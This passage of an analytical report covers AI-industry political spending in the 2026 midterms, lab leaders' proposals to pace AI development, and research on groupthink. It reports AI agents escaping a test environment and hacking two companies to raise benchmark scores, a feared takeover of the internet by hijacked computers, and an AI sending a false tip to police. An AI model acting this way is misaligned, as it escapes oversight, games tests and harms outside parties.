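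Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, spent $15 million supporting him. You Can Push Back, a committee associated with the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, added $1.9 million, and Dream NYC, funded mainly by an Anthropic employee and a trader at Jane Street, added $0.6 million. His supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one, but he lost the June primary.

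The industry's donors spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation, having co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on new data centres. The result was therefore at most a partial victory for Leading the Future. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin's group favours regulation, so he has an interest in this explanation, and the $17.5 million must also have helped Bores. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found that each network's own poll favoured its side, so private polls don't settle the question.

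Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other politicians. *The Influence Machine* cites an online analysis in which unnamed contacts in Washington said that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid supporting AI safety. If that happened, it would be agenda-setting, because it would keep bills from being proposed. But the evidence is second-hand, and some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the super PACs and won his race for the Utah Senate the same day Bores lost.

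Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other in November. About half the money came from Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's backers set up late in the campaign to help candidates who supported data centres. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats also took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that day, so Graham might have lost regardless of the spending.

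In Florida's general election, the industry network backed the Democrat and the safety donors backed the Republican. Public First spent nearly half of its money there attacking another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Its side spent about five times as much as Think Big and lost. Although this was again a good year for Democrats, the race is hard to reconcile with the idea that money decides elections or that each donor network supports only one party.

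### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on helping candidates who lost.

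A donor can get a high win rate without changing any results. Suppose a committee backs 80 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance. It should expect about 88 winners even if its advertisements have no effect. To show influence, it would need evidence that its candidates did better than similar candidates who received no money.

Some of Leading the Future's victories were easy. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann, both Texas Republicans. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that neither race was close, since both candidates won more than half the primary vote and avoided a run-off. In November the network lost all three races that Gage classes as competitive, though it had mostly stayed away from such contests. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*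 that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The populist committees' record deserves the same scepticism. Gage reports that they were "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted, but both committees counted the defeat of Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, so there were only ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost heavily. The tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more interesting because a swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat.

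Supporting likely winners may buy influence over them even if it doesn't change the election. A member of Congress who was always going to win may still take a donor's call, or worry that the donor will fund an opponent next time. Public First may have hoped for this kind of influence when it spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission. The better measure of both networks' influence is how the people they supported vote on overriding state laws, compared with members who held the same views beforehand and received no support.

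### The data centre votes

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They went against the industry in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks the results down:

- Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.
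- They rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, seven of which were non-binding.
- In Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected a review requirement for large developments, which was the industry's only win.

The win rate of 40 out of 41 probably overstates how strongly Americans in general would vote against data centres. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, and four of the 41 concerned separate pieces of land in Wilmington, Ohio. But when a town bans data centres, a developer can't build one there unless the town or a court changes the rule, so nobody has to infer the vote's effect from a politician's later behaviour.

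The votes also came from outside both donor networks. Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that people were worried about electricity bills and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to campaigns that Black environmental organisers had run for years against pollution and high utility costs. These organisers had far less money than Leading the Future, but they were asking neighbours about a nearby building, which is easier to campaign on than federal preemption.

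### Whether competing donors widened the choice

The case for competition between donors is that a single rich network could have made AI regulation too dangerous for politicians to support. Public First offered backing to candidates in both parties who took that risk. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) recounts an interview with The Intercept in which Bores credited the spending with making AI a more prominent issue. He lost the race, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the people who spent $8.2 million against him.

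The two groups still offered a fairly narrow choice. Both programmes assumed that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would go on building advanced AI, and neither was mainly about jobs, electricity or whether a town wants a data centre. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it supported national rules "with strong and smart guardrails", while Public First wanted binding duties on frontier labs. That difference matters a good deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, and to anyone who thinks their models could cause a catastrophe.

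Most voters did not hear even that disagreement, because so many of the advertisements were about other subjects. The competition probably did more to widen the range of policies politicians felt able to support than the range voters considered. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The donors seem to have followed that concern as much as they created it. Building the Future began advertising only in mid-October, after local campaigns had put data centres on the ballot.

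## AI company leaders and the 2026 proposals to slow down

Seven weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that AI development should slow down. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed the same day. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were funding opposing candidates in the elections. Close ties ought to help most in a case like this, because no laboratory can slow the whole field alone, and the four men had many. Musk had invested in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, and co-founded OpenAI with Altman, and Amodei had worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic.

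### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training, and by the end of the month Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

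A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

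OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign in November 2023. The 2026 signatories addressed the government instead of their employers, and they made no commitments that could be verified or broken. The letter was also only partly an effort by staff to pressure their leaders, because senior people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who by then had his own laboratory.

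Anthropic had taken its position before the letter appeared. In June its Anthropic Institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The employees may have had more effect on OpenAI, which responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But the hack had happened only days earlier and could have prompted the same statement. Chief executives probably did learn something useful from the letter. A laboratory that slows down risks losing researchers to a faster rival, and the letter showed that researchers at rival laboratories also wanted the ability to slow down.

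### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. He had also seen in the Hugging Face hack what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still thought the pause proposed by some in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

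Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of the replies, all of them public posts on X:

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he said or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators would get access like that of employees |
| 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX, which now owns xAI | "Dario is right" |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on pacing; promised evaluators the same access |
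| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct; the details needed work |

Only Amodei and Altman promised to do anything, and both promises were about giving evaluators access, not about slowing down. Under Amodei's plan, a team from an organisation such as METR would work inside each company, check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He did not propose letting them stop a training run. The rest of his plan depended on agreement from others. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

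Berkowitz reports no private talks before the posts, so this is weak evidence that personal contact produced the agreement. A stranger could have read the essay and replied on X just as quickly. The men's ties had produced nothing similar in many years, and the agreement came less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack. They also had a political reason to speak, because members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that embracing safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

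### The coordination problem

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had failed partly because no laboratory could be confident that the others would stop. The table below uses invented payoffs for two laboratories, A and B, to show this difficulty. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories prefer a joint slowdown, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1. But a laboratory that slows down alone gets nothing, because it loses customers and staff and its rival builds the dangerous models anyway. Racing while the other slows down is worth 2. If A assigns probability *p* to B slowing down, then slowing down is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is the better choice only if *p* is above one half, so a rise in A's confidence in B from 40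 to 60 per cent would lead A to slow down instead of racing.

Close ties among AI company leaders can make a slowdown easier to coordinate. A chief executive who has worked with a rival can judge better than a stranger whether that rival is sincere. If one company hears that another has started an unusually large training run, a phone call may clear up the matter before both speed up again. Even a public endorsement helps, because it shows employees and investors at every company that the others take the idea seriously.

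The benefit depends on what a laboratory gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose this gain is 4 instead of 2, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is now worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than slowing down, however much A trusts B. In this version, which is the prisoner's dilemma, a friendly call is weak evidence that the rival will slow down, since a rival who planned to cheat would make the same call.

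A penalty can deter laboratories from racing when trust can't. If evaluators catch a cheating laboratory with probability *q* and it then pays a penalty *F*, racing is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty, *q* × *F*, is greater than 1. Evaluators would have to catch more than half of all breaches if the penalty were 2, and more than a fifth if it were 5. Amodei's evaluators would raise *q*, but the September promises included no penalty beyond embarrassment.

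Anthropic offered in June to slow down if others did, but its stock market listing gives it a reason to keep racing even if they do. A founder may fear winning the race while shareholders hope to win it, and outsiders can't tell which motive will prevail. The four men's history also gives them little reason to trust one another. Musk was appealing the dismissal of his lawsuit against Altman, and Amodei had left OpenAI to compete with it. Given these doubts, it was sensible of Amodei to begin with verification.

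### Laboratories outside the agreement

The table includes only the two laboratories. If a third laboratory keeps racing, the joint slowdown is worth less to both A and B, however much they trust each other. Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they were nine months ahead, for example, a twelve-month delay would put them three months behind.

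Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. No Chinese company took part in the September exchange, and American executives cannot use their friendships in San Francisco to inspect data centres in China. Only governments could plausibly negotiate such inspections. The US government has sent mixed signals. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal on 2 October, soon after a summit with Xi Jinping made some progress. Amodei later praised White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not show either side how fast the other was training its models.

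### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between rivals to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

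Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep customers from switching to the other. If they agreed to release models half as often, they could save billions while their customers paid the same price for older products. Their lawyers could describe the agreement as a safety measure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was a sincere slowdown or a cartel.

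*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the legal risk varies with the design of a pause. A laboratory that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement, but its rivals can carry on. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. Contracts between each laboratory and a shared auditor, who could order pauses after a failed test, would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

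Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that competition on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat a catastrophic risk from AI more generously, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Less drastic cooperation is easier to protect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that competition policy could allow joint safety testing and information sharing without giving up its core principles.

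Within about a week of the September posts, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint was built from public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers may struggle to prove an agreement, since the companies' firm promises concerned evaluators, who do not reduce output. But the case shows that when executives discuss their plans publicly, they inform the public and Congress but also supply evidence against themselves.

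AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies' leaders could get a meeting with almost anyone in Washington, but they did not get the exemption, which was what Amodei's plan most needed. An American exemption would not have covered Europe, where the companies had nobody to ask for one, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

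### The White House accord

What they got was a one-page document. On 29 September, after a meeting at the White House, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, set out its main terms. Each company would:

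- put in place "robust internal controls";
- work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls worked;
- set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports.

The controls were supposed to keep models from hacking other systems, a direct response to the events of July. None of the terms limited how fast anyone could develop AI. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned to name about ten people to oversee it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, when he listed the agencies that would pursue wrongdoers.

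Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the job as done. The accord's text supports the view that it is a start a little better, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". But Trump, who was one of the signatories, opposed federal legislation at the time.

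### Amodei's outline for a law

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), aimed more at lawmakers and the public than at his competitors. He proposed legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could take over its own development and regulate the overall pace of the most advanced work. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

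Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The criticism is fair, since the length of any delay should depend on how likely the safety work is to succeed.

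A law would address several problems that trust leaves unsolved. It would bind a company even if its leaders changed their minds, and it could back the evaluators' reports with penalties. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Such an act still could not bind laboratories in China.

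### Regulatory capture

On the night of the September posts, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He made the same charge against the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had his own AI investments, but the charge still deserves an answer.

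Sacks was asking each laboratory to slow down, although in the payoff table a laboratory that does so gains nothing if the other races. A company could fail his test out of greed, or just because it believes that slowing down alone would achieve little. Anthropic has since partly met the challenge by delaying training and admitting evaluators, neither of which required a new law.

The effect on competitors would depend on details Amodei's principles don't specify. A waiting period would hold back the most advanced companies first, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. Permanent evaluators and repeated audits could protect the incumbents if the law also covered small developers. The antitrust exemption was the most worrying request, because it would have let the largest companies jointly restrain themselves while making it harder for customers to sue.

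Sacks's support for the accord is harder to reconcile with his warnings. If Anthropic's leaders are too self-interested to propose a law, trusting them to police themselves is odd. He could answer that voluntary controls at least don't keep anyone out of the market.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, made nearly the opposite complaint. On 18 November 2026 it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according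 to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

A coalition this broad can't have had a single reason for signing, but the central charge is serious. Amodei gives the main reply in his second essay, published 12 days later. He argues that a careful company in the lead can start a "race to the top", because rivals copy practices that attract good staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

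His theory gained some support in September, when Altman matched the promise on evaluators within two and a half hours. But that promise required fairly little sacrifice, and the theory would be more convincing if a rival copied a more demanding one, such as a delay in training. The critics need to show that the field would move more slowly without Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be racing.

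### Companies writing their own rules

Someone could accept all of Amodei's warnings about the danger and still object to his role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to regulate the race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harms would require legal liability and regulation.

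Events on the day of the accord supported them. As the companies promised better internal controls, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hack. The signatories can fairly reply that outsiders lack the access to write good technical rules alone, and that waiting for Congress would have meant no rules in the meantime. Amodei also wrote that society must have a say, but his essays, like the accord, started with proposals from inside the industry. Customers, smaller developers and others who may bear the risks could only react to proposals that others had drawn up.

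### What had been adopted by December 2026

| Proposal | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody; it contains no promise | None | A request to the government |
| September promises | Embedded evaluators | The evaluators can report it | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
| White House accord | Outside auditors, company directors and a planned oversight board | None announced | Signed by six companies |
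| Amodei's outline | Evaluators and the government | The government could block training | Needs an act of Congress |

The companies had adopted some ways of checking on one another's safety but had announced no joint limit on the speed of AI development, and Anthropic had decided on its own to delay.

The White House took a much firmer position on one duty after Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Three weeks earlier, it had left the companies to police themselves.

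## When close ties help coordination and when they produce groupthink

Close ties may help people act together, but they can also make their agreement less informative than it looks. The four heads of AI companies who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 had long known one another and had heard the same arguments, so their endorsements could be counted as four independent opinions or as something closer to one.

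### What twenty opinions are worth

Suppose *n* equally accurate advisers each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a new model will escape from its test environment. The errors of any two advisers have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the estimates are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large, because each adviser partly repeats the mistakes of the others. The group is therefore as accurate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers.

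| Advisers | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The total never exceeds 1/*r*, however many advisers join. That limit is 10 in the middle column and 2 in the last. At *r* = 0.5, going from 20 advisers to 100 adds almost nothing. Adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to those of the 20 would raise the total from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the person taking the advice gave the outsider about a third of the weight. Giving all 21 advisers equal weight would raise it only to about 2.1.

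Nobody has measured *r* for the people who advise governments or donors on AI. Two friends who study different evidence may make less similar mistakes than two strangers who rely on the same report, so friendship doesn't necessarily make *r* high.

People can also end up agreeing without trying to. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn privately draws three and announces which colour seems more common. If the first person says red, they must have drawn at least two reds. Even if the next person draws two blues and a red, the two draws combined are either tied or 4–2 for red, so it makes sense for them to say red too. Later people reason the same way, and the whole group can settle on the wrong colour even when their combined draws pointed to the right one.

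Economists call this an *information cascade*. In laboratory experiments, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, although some people rely on their own draw, which helps everyone after them. An open letter has a similar weakness if later signers join because of who signed before them. The number of signatures is then weak evidence of how many people examined the question for themselves.

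### Why a sparser network can learn better

People in the marble example receive evidence regardless of what they believe, but researchers have to decide what to investigate. In Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on whichever treatment seems more promising, and only work on the new one produces evidence about it.

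In the example, the new treatment really is better. Researchers C and D try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Such results have a probability of 40 per cent if the treatment is better and 60 per cent if it is worse. The table shows how strongly each researcher believes that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | Before the experiments | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
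|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the four share their results, every belief falls below one half and they all go back to the old treatment. Using the old treatment yields no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have run another experiment and might have corrected the error.

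Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, with 10,000 runs for each network. A ring, in which each researcher hears only from two neighbours, reached the right answer most often but was slowest. A network in which everyone heard from everyone was fastest but reached the right answer least often. A ring with one extra-connected member fell in between on both measures. Among all possible networks of six people, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and sparser networks did better. How unequally people shared the ties made no difference, so in this model a famous figure at the centre does not cause the errors.

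Zollman extended the model in 2010 by letting researchers hold graded beliefs about the success rate instead of choosing between two values. Sparse networks again did better because disagreement lasted longer. Giving the researchers stubborn opinions at the start had the same effect without cutting any ties.

### Where the advantage disappears

Zollman had set the success rates of the two treatments at 50 and 50.1 per cent, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with other values (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

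The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring reached the right answer every time and the fully connected network did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the full network. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

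Sparse ties therefore help only small groups that have little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would rather have researchers keep testing an unpopular option, or require stronger evidence before anyone drops one. They also cite models in which some members simply push their own view, and better-connected networks do better in those models. This matters for AI because companies pay for research on their own products, and a scientist who hears only from those companies is less likely to notice a bias.

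AI strategy seems to resemble the difficult cases. For years few people worked on it, evidence was scarce, and plans were hard to compare. But a strategy for governing AI can't be tested in batches of 1,000 trials, as options in the simulations are. The simulations can therefore show one way a circle could go wrong, but not how often it happens.

### Experiments on groups

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a conclusion similar to Zollman's. They simulated people searching for the best solution to a complicated problem. Each person copied a neighbour who was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change to their own solution. The well-connected groups led at first, but everyone in them soon copied the same fairly good answer, and the sparsely connected groups overtook them.

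Experiments with people gave less consistent results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), had networks of 16 people search a map online for the most valuable spot. The better-connected networks did better, even though the map had the features that were supposed to favour sparse ones. But in a 2008 experiment cited by Rosenstock and colleagues, less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Zollman's overview concludes that even the simple question of whether more connections are good has no single answer.

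Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) asked groups of 40 people to estimate quantities and then revise their answers after seeing other people's. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts, but when one person had far more contacts than the rest, it moved towards that person's first guess. Zollman reports the same effect in another experiment. This influence helps if the central person knows more than the others, and theory suggests that in the best networks the most reliable members have the most ties.

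This seems to contradict the treatment model, in which an unequal distribution of ties did no harm. The results probably differ because the people in these experiments received no new evidence. They could only average one another's opinions, so a central member's first guess counted repeatedly. A circle arguing about the distant future of AI has similarly little new evidence to go on.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

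Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, proposed the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain failures of American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that a close-knit group is prone to groupthink when it is cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who makes their preference known, lacks a regular procedure for comparing options and is under stress. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, pressure dissenters and take silence for agreement. The group considers few alternatives and does not plan for failure.

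Later research supports only part of Janis's account of groupthink. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while closeness and stress did not. Laboratory experiments on closeness have given mixed results. Janis also started from well-known disasters, and equally friendly groups that made good decisions attract less attention.

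If Tetlock and colleagues are right, friendships within a circle are a poor guide to whether it suffers from groupthink. It is more useful to know whether the leader speaks first and whether someone is assigned to argue for the alternative. The marble example also shows that failure to consider an option does not prove groupthink, because people can make a mistake by following one another even if they don't value agreement.

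### How a few developers can move the rest

Central members may be more useful when a group needs to act together. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race of up to 1,024 developers towards a powerful AI. Each developer either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them works *s* times as fast but faces a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers compete with their neighbours in the network and tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

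In a short race the final prize matters most. Two careful developers split it, while two careless ones split it *s* times as quickly but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off if both are careful whenever *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize. Against a rival equally likely to be either, a careful developer expects a quarter of the prize, and a careless one expects three-quarters of it multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Being careful is then the better choice only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. If carelessness makes work 1.5 times as fast, careful development is better for all once the risk of disaster passes 33 per cent, but developers tend towards carelessness until the risk reaches 78 per cent.

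This conflict remains when every developer competes with every other, or only with a few neighbours on a grid. It is much smaller in networks where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few. Hubs take part in more contests and can earn more in total, so others copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers permanently careful. In the short race, converting a few hubs led many other developers to become careful too, and converting less connected developers afterwards added little.

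The same influence can do harm in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the distant prize. One permanently careful developer out of a thousand, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make everyone careful. When the risk of disaster was low, this stopped innovation that would have benefited society. In the short race, the method failed when there were too few committed developers, even if they received extra money or worked faster. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, as if every tie had a cost, the advantage of having hubs almost vanished.

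The model offers some support for Amodei's hope that a careful leader can start a "race to the top". But its links represent competition and imitation, so it provides no evidence that friendship between chief executives helps. That support is also limited because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and the model's committed developers stay careful whatever the consequences for them. Anthropic would not count as one of them, because it dropped the kind of unilateral commitment that the two-laboratory payoff table showed to be hard to keep.

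### The long reluctance to slow AI

For most of its history, the circle most worried about extinction from AI tried to make advanced AI safe and put little effort into slowing it down. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts tried to explain why in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She wrote that people around her had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing AI down, but warned that she had only one person's view of a large community.

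Some of the reasons Grace had heard against trying to slow AI were strategic. The most careful developers would slow down first, which would let reckless ones or other countries take the lead. Worldwide coordination looked hopeless, regulators did not understand AI, and safety research might be most productive just before dangerous systems arrived. A more personal reason was that campaigning against AI progress would mean turning on friends at the laboratories, whose goodwill might help safety later.

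Two of the largest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two laboratories doing the most to make AI more powerful. An August 2022 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast compared this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Few countries have seriously pursued human cloning, and they didn't need to negotiate a treaty before holding back. She also noticed that the same people who were enthusiastic about tackling the enormous obstacles to designing a safe superintelligence treated the obstacles to slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it.

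Opinion shifted over about a year. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a widely read argument for containment from April 2022, then Grace's essay, then Eliezer Yudkowsky's April 2023 call to shut down advanced AI development. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had appeared two weeks earlier. By 2025, according to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark saw two camps, one that wanted to reach superintelligence first and safely and one that did not want a race at all. In a poll of 39 votes described under the same post, about 60 per cent were for never building AGI, pausing now or pausing after some trigger.

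### Groupthink or a reasonable judgement

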